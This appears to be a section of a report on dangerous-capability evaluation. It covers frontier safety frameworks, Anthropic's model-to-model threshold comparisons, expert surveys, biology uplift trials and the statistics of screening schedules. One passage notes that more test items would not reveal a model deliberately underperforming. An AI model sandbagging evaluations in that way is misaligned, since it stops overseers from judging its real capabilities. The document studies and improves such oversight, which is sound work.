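OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) made a similar distinction between automated "scalable evaluations", which had indicator thresholds, and "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. When a model crossed an indicator threshold, an internal safety group could treat it as having the capability or ask for a deep dive. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) used early warning evaluations. Their alert thresholds were meant to be low enough that a model couldn't go from below the threshold to a critical capability level between two rounds of testing.

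The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to full risk assessments, with model evaluations that meet detailed standards of rigour. Between these assessments, signatories run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points such as a certain amount of training or time. The Code also allows less work for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

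Compressed subsets are better suited to comparing a model with a reference model than to judging an absolute score, because an error that shifts both models' scores alike largely cancels when they answer the same items. But a subset with a wide margin of error could make a more dangerous model look equivalent to the reference. The evaluator should therefore have to show that any increase in dangerous capability is small, not just fail to find a statistically significant one.

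#### Comparisons with stronger models

Anthropic now makes many of its threshold judgements by comparing models with each other. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model is the most capable Sonnet but does not extend the frontier set by the company's larger models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the higher thresholds and that Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests. On an index that combines many tests, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12.

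Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, because, it said, the model was not at the frontier. Haiku 5.5 scored below Opus 5 on four tests relevant to known weapons, and Anthropic judged it to be well below Opus 5.5 in its ability to help develop new weapons.

This is an efficient way to use limited testing, but it has two weaknesses. If Anthropic's judgement of Opus 5.5 was wrong, its judgements of the smaller models may be wrong too. A model that is weaker overall can also be better at a particular skill. In one part of one test, Haiku 5.5 was better than Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so it did not change its conclusion. A compressed general index could easily lack an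 item that would reveal such an exception.

#### Judgements about the strongest models

For its strongest models, Anthropic relies on broader evidence. It concluded that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research partly because it had seen no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that AI had caused. The model's score of 55.8% on the internal engineering test and external testing by METR also supported this conclusion.

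For new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, expert red-teaming mattered most. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains on automated tests, but experts found it weak at generating new ideas and poor at strategic judgement. Opus 5.5 still had these weaknesses. It sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made errors that a non-expert would not notice.

Anthropic no longer needs to measure precisely whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons. It finds this difficult to determine with full confidence for any model, so it treats its recent models as if they pass and applies the safeguards.

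Expert judgement can also be wrong. When Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. The company contacted all five because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. It found that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported a final count of zero out of 16. But if it followed up only with employees who had said yes, the count could only go down. A more neutral procedure would also check some of the negative answers.

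Developers can also change the thresholds in human trials. In one trial, experts with access to a model wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of 18. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of rising capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. The averages were 5.8 and 6.6, so the change did not affect either result, but a model averaging three failures would have crossed the first threshold and not the second. The gap between the two thresholds is larger than the difference most compression errors would make.

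### Test scores and real assistance

Even a perfectly measured test score may be a poor guide to how much a model helps someone in practice. On SecureBio's test of virology knowledge, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored about 48%, more than double the experts' average of 22.1%. In a planning exercise with groups of eight to ten people, participants wrote a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with help from Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, but every participant made critical errors.

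Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with AI models or with the internet alone. Together, their tasks resembled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

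This is strong evidence that a model's high test score doesn't automatically mean it can make a novice competent in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The two percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the results are compatible with effects ranging from a large reduction in the completion rate to nearly a threefold increase. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

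Because of the gap, a developer cannot conclude that a model is dangerous just because it crosses a cut-off on a knowledge test. A score far below the cut-off is more useful if the harm requires that knowledge, because it helps rule out the danger. The test no longer serves this purpose once models start to pass it.

### Frequent screening followed by full evaluation

A laboratory trial takes months, so a developer cannot repeat one for every checkpoint or software update, but can run a short automated test far more often. The case for combining them is that the short test only has to show whether a model is close enough to the threshold to justify a full evaluation, not whether it is dangerous.

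The 42-problem test misses a model with a true rate of 55% about 26% of the time when used as a final verdict with a 50% cut-off, but only 2.5% of the time when used as a screen with a 40% alert level. The lower level also causes more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 30% would set off an alert 8% of the time, and one at 40% half the time. This trade-off is acceptable if the developer can afford the full evaluation and actually carries it out.

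The alert level also has to allow for progress between tests. If the model's score could grow by g points a month and T months pass between tests, the developer could set

alert level = threshold − gT − 1.645 × SE

where the last term allows for an unlucky draw of items in 95% of cases. Suppose g is three points, the threshold is 50%, and the developer can afford 1,200 answers a year, with a new random subset each time. The table gives the margins in percentage points.

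| Schedule | Items per test | Margin for growth | Margin for sampling | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 23 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Every month | 100 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Every three months | 300 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Every six months | 600 | 18 | 3 | 21 |

Monthly tests of 100 items allow the smallest margin here, so they lead to the fewest unnecessary full evaluations. Very frequent tests are too noisy, and rare ones leave the model too much time to improve. The best schedule depends on the assumed growth rate, which a developer can only estimate from earlier models. A sudden jump in capability would invalidate the calculation.

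Repeated screening should use new problems each time. If a model with a true rate of 55% took two independent 42-problem tests with a cut-off of 50%, it would score below the cut-off on both only about 7% of the time. If both tests used the same unusually hard problems, the second would add little protection. A developer with only 45 suitable problems could not draw a second set of 42 new ones, so it would need to write more or accept a larger margin.

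A screen also measures the model only with the tools and prompts the evaluator provides. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about 40 hours to make the code in one task run 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the usual supporting software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version of that software. A screen using the usual software would have put the model well below the 40-hour level. Adding more test items would not have corrected this, nor would it reveal a model that was deliberately underperforming.

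The developer should therefore schedule some full evaluations regardless of the screening results, especially for a model more capable than any before it or after a major change in tools or training. These evaluations also check the screening. If one finds a serious capability in a model that never triggered an alert, the developer knows that the alert level was too high or that the screening items tested the wrong thing.
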